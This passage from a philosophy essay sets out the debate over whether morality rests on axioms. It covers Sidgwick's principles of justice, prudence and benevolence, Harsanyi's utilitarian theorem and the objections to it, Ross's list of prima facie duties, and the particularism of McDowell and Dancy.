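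Sidgwick also concluded that people tend to look at consequences when deciding where these duties stop. Breaking a promise seems wrong because it disappoints expectations that one has deliberately raised, so how wrong it is seems to depend on how much harm the disappointment does. This suggested that the duty to keep promises is a subordinate rule within utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall.

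Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, objects that this argument moves too quickly from the claim that people consider consequences to the claim that they consider nothing else. If I have injured someone and can either compensate them or give a stranger an equal benefit, a utilitarian should be indifferent. Most people think the person I injured has the stronger claim, even if the stranger would gain somewhat more. They would change their minds if the stranger's life were at stake, but that shows only that the duty to compensate has limits.

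Hurka also denies that conflicts between duties are contradictions, since duties may be prima facie, as Nadia's were. He concedes more to Sidgwick's complaint about vague boundaries. If people have a self-evident intuition that they ought to keep promises, it should be clear from the intuition which promises it covers, and often it isn't. This doesn't clearly favour utilitarianism, though, because a utilitarian must choose between maximising total and average happiness, and neither choice is self-evident.

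### Justice, prudence and benevolence

Sidgwick thought that more abstract principles did better. Sidgwick puts forward three:

- Justice: if an act is right for one person and wrong for another, there must be some difference between the two cases besides the fact that they are different people.
- Prudence: people should aim at their own good on the whole, and the mere fact that something comes later is no reason to care less about it.
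- Benevolence: people should regard anyone else's good as much as their own, except where it is smaller, less certain or harder to bring about.

The principle of treating like cases alike rules out special pleading, but almost every moral theory can accept it, including a soldier's code and a pacifist's. The principle of prudence allows people to discount a future pleasure because it may never arrive, but not simply because it is in the future.

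Hurka cites a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit that tests equal concern for every part of one's life. A patient wakes in hospital with no memory of the day before. Either she had a long and very painful operation yesterday, or she will have a shorter and less painful one today. She would reasonably hope that she had the longer one yesterday, although that means more pain in her life as a whole. The case is awkward for the view that timing never matters. But she can't change what happened yesterday, so the case does little to undermine Sidgwick's advice about choosing between now and later.

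Benevolence does most of the work, and Sidgwick derives it in three steps:

1. From the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than another's.
2. A rational being ought to aim at good generally, and not merely at some part of it.
3. Therefore each person ought to regard anyone else's good as much as their own, with the exceptions above.

The second premise is hard to distinguish from the conclusion, and the first alone does not give anyone a reason to act impartially. A father can agree that his daughter is no more important to the universe than any other child, and still ask why he should take the universe's point of view when he decides whom to feed.

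Sidgwick tried to support both prudence and benevolence with an argument about wholes and parts. A life is a whole made up of moments, and the good of everyone is a whole made up of the goods of individuals. In each case it seems arbitrary to favour one part over another that is just like it. Hurka parodies this argument by pointing out that pleasures and pains are also parts of a whole, the sum of a person's feelings, yet nobody concludes that we should promote pains as well as pleasures. We can't use the principle until we know which wholes matter, which is what the egoist and the utilitarian disagree about.

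Benevolence, the principle that each person should aim at the good of all, would, however, supply a premise missing from the best-known argument for utilitarianism. In 1861 John Stuart Mill argued that happiness is desirable because people desire it, and that since each person's happiness is a good to that person, the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. Sidgwick points out that if each person desires only their own happiness, nobody need desire the happiness of all, and a group can't have a desire that none of its members has.

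### Two readings of benevolence

Hurka mainly objects that the meaning of Sidgwick's axiom changes. With the clause "other things equal", the axiom requires people to promote the general good unless some other duty outweighs this. Almost everyone can accept that, including Kant, whom Sidgwick cites in support but who did not think that benevolence permits lying or killing. But this reading doesn't yield utilitarianism, because it leaves room for other duties.

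Without the clause, the axiom requires people always to do whatever produces the most good, and utilitarianism follows if we identify the good with happiness. But then it would be right to kill an innocent person whenever this brought slightly greater benefits to others. Few people find that self-evident, and many are certain that it is false. Hurka concludes that the axiom, like the duty to keep promises, has one version that people accept and another that yields definite conclusions.

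Sidgwick thought that a modern "plain man" would say without hesitation that it is not right to seek his own happiness at the cost of someone else's greater happiness. Hurka notes that Sidgwick had not done a survey, and Parfit called the claim false. A man who spends £2,000 on a holiday could probably find a stranger who would get more happiness from the money. If someone pointed this out, he might feel uncomfortable, but it isn't obvious that he would agree he had done wrong.

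One could defend Sidgwick by keeping the weaker reading and adding that no other moral principle is self-evident, so nothing would outweigh benevolence. Hurka replies that the case for utilitarianism would then rest on a long and disputable argument against every rival duty, and would lack the certainty of an axiom.

A better defence takes the axiom to mean only that, in so far as people aim to promote good, they should pursue everyone's good and not just their own. This is stronger than the "other things equal" version because it rules out any basic reason to favour one's own good over an equal good for somebody else. It also fits Sidgwick's text, which repeatedly contrasts one's own good with another's and doesn't mention killing or lying. Kant could plausibly have accepted this reading.

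The rescued axiom still permits constraints on promoting the good. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth and using the organs. The axiom requires the surgeon to count the good of all six equally, but it doesn't settle whether killing is an acceptable way to promote that good. Someone who believes that killing the innocent is wrong can therefore consistently accept the axiom. Sidgwick's defenders can fairly say that he didn't equivocate, because he saw that he still had to show that benevolence was the only basic principle or the supreme one. But they have to give up the idea that utilitarianism follows from the axiom.

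Even the narrower axiom is disputable. It implies that a mother has no basic reason to give medicine to her own child when a stranger's child would benefit slightly more. Sidgwick answers that people generally do the most good by looking after those close to them. That explains why parents should usually put their children first, but not why this mother may do so when she knows the stranger's child would gain more. Many people are more confident that she may favor her own child than they are of any principle about the universe.

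Sidgwick's defenders also deny that he held his opponents to a stricter standard than himself. He asked only that axioms approximately satisfy the four tests, and benevolence may satisfy them better than a list of duties does. When utilitarians are unsure what to do, it is often because they don't know what will happen, whereas someone with a list of duties may know every relevant fact and still not know which duty comes first. And since any sensible list includes a duty to do good, it has the same problem about total and average happiness. These advantages in clarity don't help benevolence pass the fourth test, because plenty of thoughtful people reject impartial benevolence. In *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, Crisp (2016) argues that utilitarianism and a plurality of basic duties are both still viable.

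### Self-interest against the general good

Sidgwick himself raised the most serious difficulty for the axioms. He thought it irrational for people to sacrifice their own happiness, but he also thought it self-evident that they should aim at the happiness of all. Following either principle usually leads to the same acts, since helpful and honest people tend to live better. The principles conflict, however, if a witness could free twenty innocent prisoners by giving evidence but knows that the gang responsible will kill her for it.

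Sidgwick could not find an argument that would move a determined egoist. If the egoist says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, one can reply that other people's happiness is too. But he may say only that his happiness is the rational end for him. Sidgwick admitted that the distinction between one person and another is real and fundamental, and that each of us is concerned with our own existence in a way that we aren't with anyone else's. He did not see how to prove that this distinction shouldn't determine what it is rational for a person to aim at. Zeke could have replied to Gewirth in the same way as the egoist.

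A God who rewarded duty and punished wrongdoing would remove the conflict, because then nobody would lose by doing right. But Sidgwick reported finding no clear intuition that such a being exists, and he refused to infer it from the wish that it were so. He helped found the Society for Psychical Research in 1882 and became its first president, partly because he hoped to find evidence of God and an afterlife. According to Skelton, he didn't believe he had found any. Sidgwick concluded that without such evidence, we would have to admit a fundamental contradiction in what seems reasonable to us. Sympathy, habit and self-interest would still keep people moral most of the time, but we would have to give up the idea of making morality completely rational.

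The Cambridge philosophers G. E. Moore and C. D. Broad could not see how God would reconcile egoism with benevolence. If egoism holds that only my happiness gives me reasons, and benevolence holds that everyone's does, they contradict each other even if they always recommend the same acts. This is a good objection to that form of egoism. But Sidgwick may have meant only that it is never rational to sacrifice one's own happiness, which allows that other people's happiness matters too. That principle conflicts with benevolence only when circumstances force a choice between them, and a just God could ensure that they never did.

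Even on this reading, the axioms can guide every choice consistently only if the universe has a feature that Sidgwick could not establish. One could reject the principle of self-interest. Some philosophers have argued that an evolutionary explanation of our belief in it undermines that principle but not the principle of benevolence, although Crisp thinks both are equally vulnerable. Sidgwick found both principles compelling, and if they are, we cannot decide which one to give up by self-evidence alone.

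### Harsanyi's axioms

Accepting benevolence doesn't settle how to combine the goods of different people. Someone who regards everyone's good equally could add up benefits or give priority to whoever is worst off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk write in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Mill and Sidgwick both took adding for granted, and that the economist John Harsanyi finally gave compelling arguments for it. Harsanyi's *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955) derives a weighted sum of people's utilities from assumptions that don't mention adding them.

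Most of these assumptions come from the theory of choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They concern a ranking of options, some of which are gambles with known probabilities:

- Completeness: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
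- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a chance of A, and otherwise C, is at least as good as the same chance of B, and otherwise C.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if someone's ranking of gambles satisfies these axioms, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that they always rank gambles by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The axioms also give us a way to find these numbers. We assign 0 to the person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. If they are indifferent between a quiet weekend at home and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the weekend has a utility of 0.7.

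People often violate the axioms, especially independence. In an example by the French economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain £1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million removed from both options, so according to independence their preference should not change. Defenders reply that the axioms describe how people ought to rank gambles, and some add that people who violate them can fall into a money pump, a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with but less money.

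Harsanyi assumes that each person's own ranking satisfies these axioms, and that the social ranking does so too. The social ranking represents what is better overall, as an impartial person would judge it. One further assumption links it to the individual rankings. This is the Pareto condition, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto:

- If everyone is indifferent between two options, they are equally good overall.
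- If one option is better for someone and worse for nobody, it is better overall.

It follows that the social value of any option is a weighted sum of individual utilities. With n people,

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where u₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is the positive weight it receives, and so on.

### A coin toss and a certain outcome

Take two people, Mina and Joe, and write their utilities as a pair with Mina's first. Suppose that (0, 0) has a social value of 0, (1, 0) has a value of a, and (0, 1) has a value of b. To find the value of a certain (0.6, 0.3), compare it with this gamble:

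- a 60 per cent chance of (1, 0)
- a 30 per cent chance of (0, 1)
- a 10 per cent chance of (0, 0)

The gamble gives Mina an expected utility of 0.6 and Joe 0.3. Each is therefore indifferent between the gamble and the certain outcome, so by the Pareto condition the two options are equally good overall. Because the social ranking also follows expected utility, the gamble is worth 0.6a + 0.3b. The certain outcome must therefore also be worth 0.6a + 0.3b, the weighted sum of their utilities. Similar comparisons cover other pairs of utilities.

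Other rules conflict with the axioms. Someone concerned about inequality might add up the square roots of people's utilities, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. Compare a fair coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) with a certain (0.5, 0.5):

| | Mina's expected utility | Joe's expected utility | Sum of utilities | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
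| Certain outcome | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both people are indifferent between a fair coin toss that gives one of them a utility of 1 and the other 0, and a certain outcome that gives each of them 0.5. The square-root rule, which adds the square roots of their utilities, gives the toss a score of √1 + √0 = 1 whichever way the coin lands, and the certain outcome √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. It therefore ranks the certain outcome higher even though neither person prefers it, which violates the Pareto condition.

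One could instead take the square roots of expected utilities, and then the toss would also score 1.41. But each of its two possible results scores only 1, so the toss would be better than either result, which violates independence.

An egalitarian may accept the first conflict and reject the Pareto condition. Mina and Joe each look only at their own prospects, but an onlooker can see that the toss is certain to leave one of them with nothing. Perhaps that is bad in a way that neither can see from their own prospects. But if the winner got 1.1 instead of 1, both would prefer the toss, and the square-root rule would still rank the certain outcome higher. The egalitarian would then be overruling both of them for the sake of an equality that neither wants enough to give up the toss.

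### Diamond's fairness objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the assumption that the social ranking satisfies independence. Suppose Mina and Joe equally need the only dose of a medicine. Giving it to Mina is as good as giving it to Joe. Independence then implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Mina. But tossing the coin seems better, because it gives Joe a fair chance.

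Harsanyi replied that people should be at least as rational when deciding for others as when deciding for themselves, so the independence axiom should apply in both cases. But this assumes that rationality requires independence even when fairness is at stake, which Diamond doubts.

There is a better argument against Diamond. Suppose the coin lands in Mina's favour. The choice is now between giving her the medicine and tossing again. Someone who always ranks a toss above giving it to Mina will keep tossing and never hand it over. Diamond's defenders can answer that Joe has already had his chance. That seems right, but it means that an outcome includes how it came about, so "Mina gets the medicine after a fair toss" and "Mina gets the medicine because somebody picked her" are different outcomes.

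Once we separate these outcomes, the conflict with Harsanyi may disappear. If being passed over without a chance is bad for Joe, his utility is below 0 when somebody simply picks Mina, say −0.1. With equal weights, the total utility is then 0.9 for picking her and 1 for tossing the coin, so the toss is also better by Harsanyi's sum.

This rescue works only if the unfairness is bad for Joe. If he never learns of it and is no worse off, then under the Pareto condition it cannot matter. Redescription also needs a limit. If we may call two outcomes different whenever someone's intuitions conflict with independence, no preference could violate that axiom, and accepting it would commit nobody to anything. Fairness seems a good reason to distinguish two outcomes, and the colour of the coin seems a bad one, but that is a moral judgement that has to come from outside the theorem.

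### What the numbers measure

Amartya Sen in the 1970s, and later John Weymark, raised a different objection. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, meaning how well people's lives go. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is a number that represents how someone ranks gambles, and it may not measure well-being.

Suppose we could measure well-being directly, and that Mina and Joe are both cautious about risking theirs. Each is indifferent between 25 units for sure and a fair coin toss between 0 and 100. Their utilities might then be the square roots of their well-being, since √25 = 5, which is the average of √0 and √100. Now compare a distribution in which Mina has 100 units and Joe has 0 with one in which each has 36. A utilitarian prefers the first, because its total well-being is 100 rather than 72. With equal weights, Harsanyi's formula ranks the second higher, because its utilities add up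 to 12 rather than 10. So although the formula looks utilitarian, here it gives extra weight to the worse off.

A defender can reply that choices under risk provide the only scale of well-being. We can say that Joe is better off today than yesterday, but it is unclear what "exactly four times better off" would mean. If such numbers get their meaning from comparisons of gambles, Sen and Weymark are appealing to a quantity that doesn't exist. Alternatively, a defender can grant that the quantity exists and argue that rational people would be neutral about risks to it, so that the two scales match. But this further premise is demanding, since a person who would refuse to gamble a decent life on a coin toss between misery and bliss does not seem irrational.

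Even if Sen and Weymark are right, the theorem shows that when people have the same attitudes to risk, an impartial judge may give extra weight to the worse off only to the extent that individuals are averse to risk in their own lives. Anyone who wants to give the worse off more weight than that must reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

### Whose good, and in what units

The theorem concerns which outcomes are better, so it doesn't settle what anyone may do to bring them about. Someone could accept every assumption and still believe that a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five. The Pareto condition also excludes some moral considerations. If a man secretly breaks a promise to his dead mother and nobody is better or worse off, the condition implies that breaking it is no worse than keeping it. Some people think breaking it is worse, and the theorem is no argument against their view,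 because the Pareto condition is one of its assumptions.

Harsanyi's formula also needs an account of what is good for each person. If a person's ranking records their preferences, it will count any wish to see a rival suffer, and it will make someone who has learned to expect little seem well off. If it records what is really good for them, someone has to say what that is, because the mathematics works equally well whether the answer is pleasure, knowledge or holiness. Sidgwick had a similar problem, since his axioms told people to promote universal good and he needed a separate, less direct argument to show that this meant happiness.

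We also lack a way to compare different people's utilities. The choice of 0 and 1 for a person's worst and best outcomes was arbitrary. We could multiply all Mina's utilities by 100 without changing how she ranks gambles, and dividing her weight by 100 would keep the social ranking the same. A claim that everyone's utility has equal weight therefore means nothing until we fix the units. Setting everyone's scale to run from 0 to 1 would fix them, but if Mina is choosing between two films and Joe between life and death, it would treat her mild disappointment as equal to his death.

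Harsanyi held that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much we know about the individuals. Many economists have doubted that any amount of information would be enough. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing utility between people. The defense draws on the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If we count each such increase as one unit, whoever feels it, we can add units across people.

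This gives a definite answer, but we need a reason to treat one person's smallest noticeable increase as equal to another's. Someone who can detect finer differences in their own moods would have more units between misery and delight, and it is not obvious that this should make their happiness count for more. Sen and Weymark's objection also applies again. A scale of noticeable increases exists independently of anyone's attitude to risk, so a person may be cautious about gambles measured on that scale, and then Harsanyi's formula would not add up happiness.

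Ng is surely right that people make these comparisons. A parent with two children knows that a broken leg is worse for one of them than a missed cartoon is for the other. The parent knows this from living with children and having been a child, and no one can use the theorem to reach a verdict without that kind of knowledge.

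## Many basic duties, or no principles at all

Ross accepted that some moral principles are self-evident, but he thought there were several and that no formula combined them. When duties conflict, he thought, people have to rely on judgement, much as a parent judges that a broken leg is worse than a missed cartoon without deriving this from anything. Two later philosophers, John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy, doubted that moral knowledge depends on principles at all. All three thought that people can get moral questions right, but they disagreed with Sidgwick about how.

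### Ross's list

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, lists these prima facie duties:

- Fidelity: keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that people make by entering a conversation.
- Reparation: making up for wrongs one has done.
- Gratitude: returning services that other people have done for one.
- Justice: preventing or correcting a distribution of happiness that doesn't match what people deserve.
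- Beneficence: improving other people's virtue, intelligence or pleasure.
- Self-improvement: improving one's own virtue or intelligence.
- Non-maleficence: not injuring others.

Ross does not claim that the list is complete, and he soon shortens it by placing justice, beneficence and self-improvement under a general duty to produce as much good as possible, which he considers self-evident. This duty is close to Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence with "other things equal" added. But Ross denies that it is the only basic duty. The people we could benefit may also be our creditors, children or friends, or people we have made promises to, and each of these relations creates its own duty.

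Ross compares the way people learn these principles with the way they learn arithmetic. A child finds that two matches and two more make four, then that the same is true of balls on a wire, and eventually sees that two and two must make four. Similarly, someone sees that one promise gives them a duty, then that another does, and eventually that any promise would. Ross has no proof to offer a reader who thinks about this and still disagrees, so he can only ask them to think again.

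### The appointment and the accident

Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but comes across a serious accident on the way and could help the victims. Ross thinks they should help. As in Nadia's case, this doesn't follow from the two duties and the facts without a further premise, that helping is the more pressing duty here. A utilitarian could derive that premise from the claim that staying to help does more good. Ross agrees that it does, but thinks this can't be the whole explanation, because people don't believe a slightly better result justifies breaking a promise. If keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else, Ross thinks most of us would say the promise should be kept. He thinks the same even if the extra unit would go to the person who received the promise.

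Utilitarians reply that the example leaves out how keeping or breaking a promise affects people's trust in promises generally. Ross answers that the example can be revised to include these effects. Suppose that keeping the promise adds 20 units by increasing trust, and that breaking it loses 30 by reducing it. Keeping the promise is then worth 1,020 units. If breaking it would bring the other person 1,051 units, the net result is 1,021, and the utilitarian must again say that the promise should be broken for the sake of one unit. Ross also imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Nobody else's trust is at stake, but Ross thinks the promise still binds.

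A utilitarian can respond that people feel this way because keeping promises is a useful habit, and that the feeling persists in odd cases where the habit has no use. The examples don't rule this out, but they do show that utilitarianism is not a summary of what most people already believe about promises.

Ross also points out that someone who breaks an appointment to help at an accident has nothing to repent, but will feel some compunction and think they should make it up to their friend. This makes sense if the promise still counted and something else outweighed it. It is harder to explain if the rule was "keep your promises except when there has been an accident", because then the promise didn't apply.

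### Why Ross does not rank the duties

A ranking of the duties would supply the missing premise, but no simple ranking seems to work. If fidelity always came before beneficence, the traveller would have to leave the victims on the road. If beneficence always came first, a solemn promise would give way to any small kindness to a stranger. As rough guidance, Ross thinks the duty not to harm people is more binding than the duty to help them, and that the duties of fidelity, reparation and gratitude are especially stringent. But he sees no general rule for how stringent any duty is in a given case.

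Ross thinks ethics differs from geometry in how its principles apply to particular cases. A triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, whatever its area or third angle. But an act that keeps a promise may also injure somebody, and whether it is right depends on everything about it that matters morally. So although the principles are as certain as axioms, a verdict about what to do is only a "considered opinion". Ross compares it with judging a poem. A reader may be sure that the imagery is beautiful and the rhythm is clumsy, but cannot deduce from this how good the whole poem is.

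Judgement therefore adds several things that are not in the list. The traveller has to notice that the people by the road are hurt and that the appointment was trivial, decide how much each fact matters, and judge the situation as a whole. Ross quotes Aristotle's remark that "the decision rests with perception" and adds that this perception is highly fallible but the only guide we have.

### Whether an unranked list gives any guidance

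Sidgwick had found that ordinary moral rules could not settle what he should do about his fellowship when they conflicted, and the same objection applies to Ross's list of duties. Ross replies that his opponents have the same problem. G. E. Moore held that people should always produce the most good, but he counted both knowledge and pleasure as good. Anyone who has to choose between them on Moore's theory must also rely on an opinion about which matters more.

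This is a fair reply to Moore, but it doesn't work against a utilitarian who thinks only happiness is good. Ross says that this utilitarian's theory is not easy to apply either, because any act affects people's pleasure in so many ways. That is true, but more facts would ease the utilitarian's difficulty and not Ross's.

Ross's better reply is that nothing guarantees that ethics is simple. When he asks himself why he ought to do something, sometimes the answer is that he promised, and sometimes it is that he has wronged someone. He can't see how to reduce either reason to the other, and he thinks it would be a mistake to assume in advance that he must be able to. He writes that "loyalty to the facts" matters more than a neat system. A theory that always gives an answer is an improvement only if its answers are right.

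The complaint is also somewhat exaggerated. Many choices involve no serious conflict, and in those the list is enough. In the others, it at least helps people see what to consider. But if a man accepts every duty on the list and still puts keeping a promise above saving a stranger's life, then on Ross's view he is making a mistake that nobody can prove to him.

### McDowell on why virtue can't be codified

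For Ross, every verdict still starts from principles. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, tries to do without them. He starts with the kind person, who can reliably tell when a situation calls for kindness. McDowell thinks this ability is a form of knowledge, something like perception. He finds it implausible that, for any reasonably adult moral outlook, such knowledge consists of general rules from which a person deduces what to do, given the facts. However carefully people wrote down their own views as a set of rules, they would eventually meet a case in which following the rules mechanically struck them as wrong. This could happen without their having changed their minds, because the rules may never have captured what they thought.

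For example, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. A concern for friends and this friend's need for comfort together explain the act. But the same person has other concerns, and on another evening might rightly have gone to the party. McDowell says the difference depends on which fact the person sees as salient. Seeing a fact as salient does not come from a ranking of concerns, because nobody could rank them in advance for every predicament.

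McDowell adds that when a virtuous person sees what matters, competing considerations are "silenced" rather than outweighed. That seems right about the party, which gives a good friend no reason to hesitate, but wrong about Ross's appointment, since the person left waiting should still get an apology.

Many people will object that if the kind person isn't following a rule, even an unconscious one, then nothing makes these judgements consistent with one another. McDowell answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1,000. Then he continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. McDowell's argument runs roughly as follows:

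1. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1,000, and his statement that he was adding 2 each time, fits both the normal way of continuing and his own.
2. So if we think that a normal pupil has a rule in their head that works like clockwork and guarantees the right answer, we are going beyond any evidence we could have.
3. We are still right to be confident that a normal pupil will write 1,002. But this confidence rests on the fact that people share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way.
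4. Therefore even the clearest cases of following a rule depend on a shared sense of similarity.
5. The fact that moral judgement depends on such a sense is therefore no reason to deny that it is rational or consistent.

This argument removes an objection to McDowell's view, but it doesn't show that ethics can't be codified. If the argument applies to "add 2", a rule anyone can state, then it applies to subjects that have rules as well as to subjects that don't. McDowell himself notes that mathematics has no hard cases of the kind found in ethics, where people go on disagreeing after they run out of arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out that Kantians would have little to worry about if the categorical imperative depended on shared practice no more than the basic rules of logic do.

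The claim that ethics can't be codified therefore rests on the many codes that have failed. Sidgwick could not make the duty to keep promises precise without losing people's agreement, and Nadia's rule about helping people in serious danger failed as soon as the brother was in danger too. But we would also expect these failures if there were a correct code that was long and hard to find.

Sidgwick had already met the view that the virtues could not be put into definite formulas. According to Hurka, in *Common Themes from Sidgwick to Ewing*, he replied that a vaguer idea of a virtue still contains a hidden reference to what is good. In Hurka's example, the Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous, but someone who refuses a robber's demand for "a penny or your life" is foolhardy. We can explain the difference if courage means accepting a risk of harm for a sufficiently great good, but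 not by saying "you just have to see it". McDowell could accept this formula and ask how great a good is sufficient. He expects any such formula to contain terms that raise hard cases of their own, as "sufficiently great" does. The formula helps to explain why an act was courageous, but it doesn't replace the judgement needed to recognise a courageous act.

### Dancy on reasons that change sides

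Dancy disputes the part of the axiom system that Ross kept, such as the principle that a promise always gives some reason to keep it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he argues that a feature can count in favor of an act in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third. He calls this the holism of reasons.

Dancy begins with reasons for belief. If something looks red to me, I normally have a reason to believe that it is red. But suppose I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. Then the fact that it looks red is a reason to believe that it is blue. My old reason no longer exists, so it hasn't just been outweighed. Dancy sees no grounds for thinking that moral reasons work differently. The fact that an act is considerate usually counts in its favour, but if a torturer is sweating from his work, the fact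 that it would be considerate to wipe his brow is no reason to do it.

The same may be true of promises. Suppose a man promises to help an acquaintance beat up a rival, but then decides not to. Ross would have to say that the promise still counts for something, but that the duty not to injure people outweighs it. Ross's own observation about compunction suggests otherwise. The traveller owed his friend an apology, but it is hard to believe that this man owes the acquaintance one. If he doesn't, the promise seems to have counted for nothing.

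Dancy also asks how seeing that a promise matters in one case could show Ross that promises must matter in every case. Ross's answer, as Hurka describes it, is that a person recognises that keeping a promise tends to make an act right, and this is already implicitly general. Dancy would say that this assumes what Ross needs to show, since the person may have recognised only that the promise makes this act right, given everything else about the situation.

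Defenders of principles can add conditions to a principle. They might say that a promise is always a reason to act if the promised act is not immoral and nobody forced the promise. Dancy replies that these are "enabling conditions", which must hold for the promise to be a reason but are not themselves reasons to keep it. The absence of a threat, for example, is not why someone keeps a promise. He thinks we can say that a promise is a reason without a full list of these conditions.

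The distinction seems sound, but it doesn't get rid of principles. If there are only a few enabling conditions, then "a promise is a reason whenever these conditions hold" is a true general principle, even though promises sometimes count for nothing. Kant arguably thought something similar about happiness, which counts in favour of an act only when the moral law permits getting it. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two philosophers who defend principles, conclude that morality could be codifiable even if Dancy's holism is true. Dancy answers that any principles would then be "cosmic accidents", but they need not be. If goodness were simply pleasure without malice, that short principle would explain why a sadist's pleasure counts for nothing and an ordinary person's counts in favour.

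Selim Berker raised a different problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. Particularists say that features "count in favour" of acts, but they deny both that a feature always counts the same way and that any finite formula turns the reasons in a case into a verdict. Berker thinks this leaves the phrase without a clear meaning. Ross can at least say that having promised to do something always counts in favour of doing it. Dancy might reply that we understand what it means for a pause to make one joke funnier and spoil another, although we have no formula for combining the features that make a joke funny.

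Particularism also seems to make it easier for people to excuse themselves. Every situation differs from every other, so someone who wants to break a promise can always find a difference and claim that it matters. Dancy advises people to look again, as hard as they can, at whether their own case is really special. He concedes that this can fail, and notes that people can also misuse principles. But someone with a biased view of their own case is likely to look again with the same bias. If they accepted a rule before they had anything to gain from breaking it, other people can hold them to it. This is a good reason to have rules, though a rule may be a useful safeguard without being true in every case.

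### Learning from a finite number of cases

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give another argument against particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They describe how moral judgements change as people learn more facts. For example, we hear that someone broke a promise and think the act was wrong. We then learn that this was the only way to save a life, and decide that it was right. When we hear that many more people died as a result, we think again that it was wrong.

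People learn words like "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples, yet they can apply them to cases they have never met. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that the acts we call wrong must therefore have something in common, which we picked up from the examples. Otherwise, they argue, nothing would explain our ability to apply the word to new cases.

The feature that wrong acts have in common may be complicated. Wittgenstein suggested that games have no common feature, only overlapping similarities. Chess and tennis are both contests, and tennis and bouncing a ball against a wall both involve a ball, but chess has no ball and bouncing a ball alone isn't a contest. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all three share the feature of being a contest or involving a ball. A longer list of alternatives might cover all games, and a similar list might cover all wrong acts.

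Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends particularism with an objection from Jay Garfield. If people learn a pattern from a few examples, the pattern must be fairly short and clear, so it is puzzling that nobody has managed to state it, even for games. This objection is weaker than it looks, because people can learn a pattern without being able to put it into words. English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", and they know the right order even for adjectives they have never combined before, but most of them could not state the rule.

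McDowell anticipated the argument and has a better reply. A pupil's ability to learn from a few examples and go on correctly to new ones is no less remarkable if we suppose that the pupil has guessed a complicated formula from those examples. McDowell thinks it is simpler to say that people who share a nature and a way of life come to notice the same similarities. *Patterns, Particularism and Seeing the Similarity* (2002) takes this further and argues that patterns in the use of a word emerge from people's practice of seeing things as similar, rather than driving that practice.

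A child learns what is funny from a limited number of jokes, and can then recognise new ones. Something must explain this, but the explanation may lie largely in what makes human beings laugh, and the jokes may have nothing else in common. If moral terms are like "funny", then Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that our judgements are not random, but we can't infer that wrong acts share a feature that someone without human responses could pick out.

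McKeever and Ridge base their argument for principles on wisdom rather than the meaning of words. A wise person can reach the right verdict in a wide range of new situations, which requires being able to tell whether anything in the situation cancels the reasons they have noticed. No one could tell this if the possible exceptions were unlimited and followed no pattern. So the reasons and exceptions must be finite in number and work in regular ways, which means that exceptionless principles exist, even if the wise person has never put them into words.

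Critics reply that McKeever and Ridge expect too much of wise people. Someone can know that a friend is annoyed without being able to exclude every other explanation of the friend's expression, and moral knowledge may not require that either. A wise person might also go wrong in a situation unlike any they had met before, which seems realistic, since even people with excellent judgement often misjudge situations in a foreign culture. McKeever and Ridge's argument makes it likely that moral reasons follow regular patterns across the situations people usually face, but it doesn't show that these patterns have no exceptions.

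### Patterns that no one can state

Even if moral judgements follow an exact pattern, nobody can derive anything from it unless they can state it, and so until then it isn't an axiom. A person's judgements may fit a rule that isn't one of their premises, just as someone can reason soundly without using the rules of logic as premises.

Nearly all the philosophers in this debate accept that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. It follows that an enormous table could, in theory, pair every possible situation with the correct verdict. Both sides generally refuse to call the table a principle, because it would be full of irrelevant details and wouldn't explain why its verdicts were correct.

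Someone might one day state the pattern more briefly, as linguists have done for parts of grammar, and that statement could then serve as an axiom. But people would accept it because it matched judgements they already trusted, so it could not be their original reason for trusting those judgements. Until someone finds such a statement, a pattern in Nadia's judgements might explain how she knew she should stay with her neighbour, but she could not cite it to someone who thought she should have kept her word.

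## Inherited prejudice as stored experience

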